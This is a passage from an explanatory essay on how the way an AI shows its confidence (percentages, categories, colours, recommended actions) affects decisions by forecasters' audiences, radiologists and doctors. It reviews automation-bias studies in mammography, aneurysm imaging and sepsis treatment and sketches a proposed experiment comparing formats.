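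Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen (2026), in *Mixed Uncertainty in One View*, tested the combination in three experiments with 296, 314 and 312 people. Participants played electricity grid operators deciding whether to shut off a circuit before strong winds could start a fire. They saw a chart with a range of forecast wind speeds and, in most cases, a note of the forecasters' confidence. The study presented the forecasters as human experts, so people might respond differently to an AI.

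Each correct decision earned 5 cents. Shutting off the circuit cost 2 cents, and leaving it on when the wind was too strong cost 10. If the chance of dangerous wind is p, shutting off earns 5p − 2 cents on average and leaving the circuit on earns 5 − 15p. The two are equal when p is 35%, so the best strategy was to leave the circuit on at 25% and shut it off at 50%.

In the first experiment, a "low confidence" note made people more likely to shut off the circuit when the chance of dangerous wind was 25%, but less likely when it was 50% or 75%. Both changes took them away from the best strategy. A "high confidence" note had little effect except at 95%. The second and third experiments broadly repeated this pattern.

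The researchers had arranged the outcomes to match the stated chances, so the note gave players no reason to choose differently, though in real life it might. If low-confidence forecasts of 25% are usually too low, an operator should treat the chance as higher. If they are unreliable but right on average, the best response is often to get more information, which players couldn't do. BI-RADS has category 0 for this purpose, and an AI's "low confidence" label would be more useful if it came with a description of the missing information.

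The second and third experiments added "medium confidence", which didn't differ consistently from "high". Fygenson and colleagues suggest that a middle level may add complexity without a clear benefit. Users in the study by Steyvers and colleagues did distinguish between three levels, but they only had to estimate how likely an answer was to be right, and a label can change people's estimates without changing what they do.

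The colour of a label can also affect how people interpret it. Participants strongly associated red, yellow and green with danger as well as with uncertainty. If an AI shows "probably benign, low confidence" in red, a patient might think the colour warns of cancer, when it refers only to the quality of the estimate.

### When the AI suggests the wrong category

An AI's category can also mislead trained radiologists. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported an experiment in which 27 radiologists assigned BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

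The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category. The numbers of radiologists come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, RSNA's 2023 press release about the study.

| Radiologists | Suggested category right | Suggested category wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

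When the AI suggested the wrong category, even very experienced radiologists chose a wrong category more than half the time. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow the AI when it suggested too high a category, which could lead to unnecessary biopsies.

The gap between the columns probably overstates the harm. Radiologists often disagree about the exact category without any AI, so they would have got some of these mammograms "wrong" anyway. The correct suggestions may also have raised their scores in the first column. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review, warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated.

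*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* offers a better comparison because its nine readers assessed the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. Of the scans where the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. With only 30 such readings per group, this doesn't show that experts are immune to automation bias, and it did affect the experts in the mammography experiment.

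RSNA reports that Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output as one possible safeguard. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* recommends adding confidence measurements, after finding that AI could lead pathologists into serious errors. This could help, because a doctor might look again at a category marked 55%. But a high percentage on a wrong category could make the error more persuasive.

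Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found that showing a percentage didn't prevent the problem. They gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI's estimate of cancer risk as a percentage and a short interpretation. For each case, half of the residents saw a suitable estimate and half saw one that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. The residents then chose a BI-RADS category and recommended a next step.

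Wrong estimates reduced the share of correct recommendations from 84.0% to 67.3%. The drop was almost entirely among residents in their first three years, whose share fell from 77.3% to 45.3%. More advanced residents made the correct recommendation about 90% of the time either way. The share of correct categories also fell, from 72.7% to 62.0%, but that drop wasn't statistically significant.

In the cases that described cancer, early-stage residents with a suitable estimate recommended the right step 92% of the time but chose a suspicious category only 44% of the time, so at least 48% of their answers combined the right step with the wrong category. When the estimate was wrong, they recommended the right step only 48% of the time. Each figure comes from just 25 answers, but the results show why researchers should measure categories and recommended steps separately.

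This study can't show whether a percentage is safer than a category, because every resident saw the same format. The interpretation beside the percentage may also have influenced the residents more than the number did. The cases were written descriptions, so the residents didn't interpret any images.

An AI can also change how confident residents are without changing the category they choose. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some residents changed a BI-RADS category because the AI pointed out a finding they had missed, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. An audit of the final categories would not show these changes in confidence, although a more confident doctor may be less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

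### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have varied both how an AI shows its confidence and whether it recommends an action. The Swedish mammography trial had no group that saw percentages. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that people's accuracy in reading X-rays generally fell when they saw an AI's heatmap and rose again when they saw its yes-or-no diagnosis with a percentage. But the diagnosis and the percentage appeared together, so either could have improved accuracy.

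The closest study of recommended actions is *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), which compared an AI that recommended a treatment with one that listed options to avoid. Doctors chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time with the recommendation and 42.9% with the list (adjusted odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 1.39 to 3.12). Neither group did significantly better than doctors without AI.

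Always following the recommended treatment would have given poor results, so the doctors must have rejected some of the bad recommendations. They seem to have used the advice as a starting point, unlike many of the radiologists who received wrong BI-RADS categories. The study shows that the form of the advice can affect decisions, but it doesn't compare categories with probabilities.

An experiment to fill the gap would need at least four groups, all using the same AI and seeing the same answers.

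| Format | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | "92%" | "92%. You can use this answer." |
| Category | "Level 1 (90% or more)" | "Level 1 (90% or more). You can use this answer." |

The category needs a neutral name, because one like "Confirm first" already contains advice. A fifth group should see no confidence information, to test whether any of the formats is better than showing none.

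Participants in an experiment should be able to use each answer or pay to check it, and they should lose money if they use a wrong one. Suppose a check costs 1 point and always finds an error. Equal numbers of answers have probabilities of 0.82, 0.88, 0.92 and 0.98 of being right, and these probabilities are accurate. Answers at 0.82 and 0.88 are in level 2, which comes with the advice to check, and those at 0.92 and 0.98 are in level 1, which comes with the advice to use the answer. The researchers tell everyone how often answers in each level are right, and randomly set how much each person loses for using a wrong answer.

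| Cost of using a wrong answer | Lowest average cost with probabilities | Lowest average cost with categories | Average cost of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 25 | 0.875 | 1.00 | 1.125 |

The advice is right for people with a cost of 10, and the experiment would show how much it helps those who can't work out the best choice themselves. The others would be wrong to follow it every time. People with a cost of 5 should use every answer, and people with a cost of 25 should check every answer except those with a probability of 0.98, which they can identify only if they see the probabilities. The experiment would also show whether these two groups notice that the advice doesn't suit them and depart from it.

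The main outcome should be the average loss from each person's decisions, since trust can rise while decisions get worse. The researchers should also record how often people check right and wrong answers. If advice helps equally with both formats, a developer can add it to a percentage and doesn't need categories. If it helps more with categories, the categories themselves add to the benefit. A second round, in which the AI is sometimes confidently wrong, could test which format makes people more likely to accept its errors.

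The experiment would have to be large. If each person provided a single outcome, the researchers would need about 1,800 people across the four groups for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of d = 0.13 between the formats at the usual 5% significance level. They would need about 7,200 people to detect a difference of the same size in how much advice helps with each format. An online study could recruit that many, but a study of radiologists would need a smaller group to read many cases each, including plenty with a cancer risk close to the 2% threshold for biopsy.
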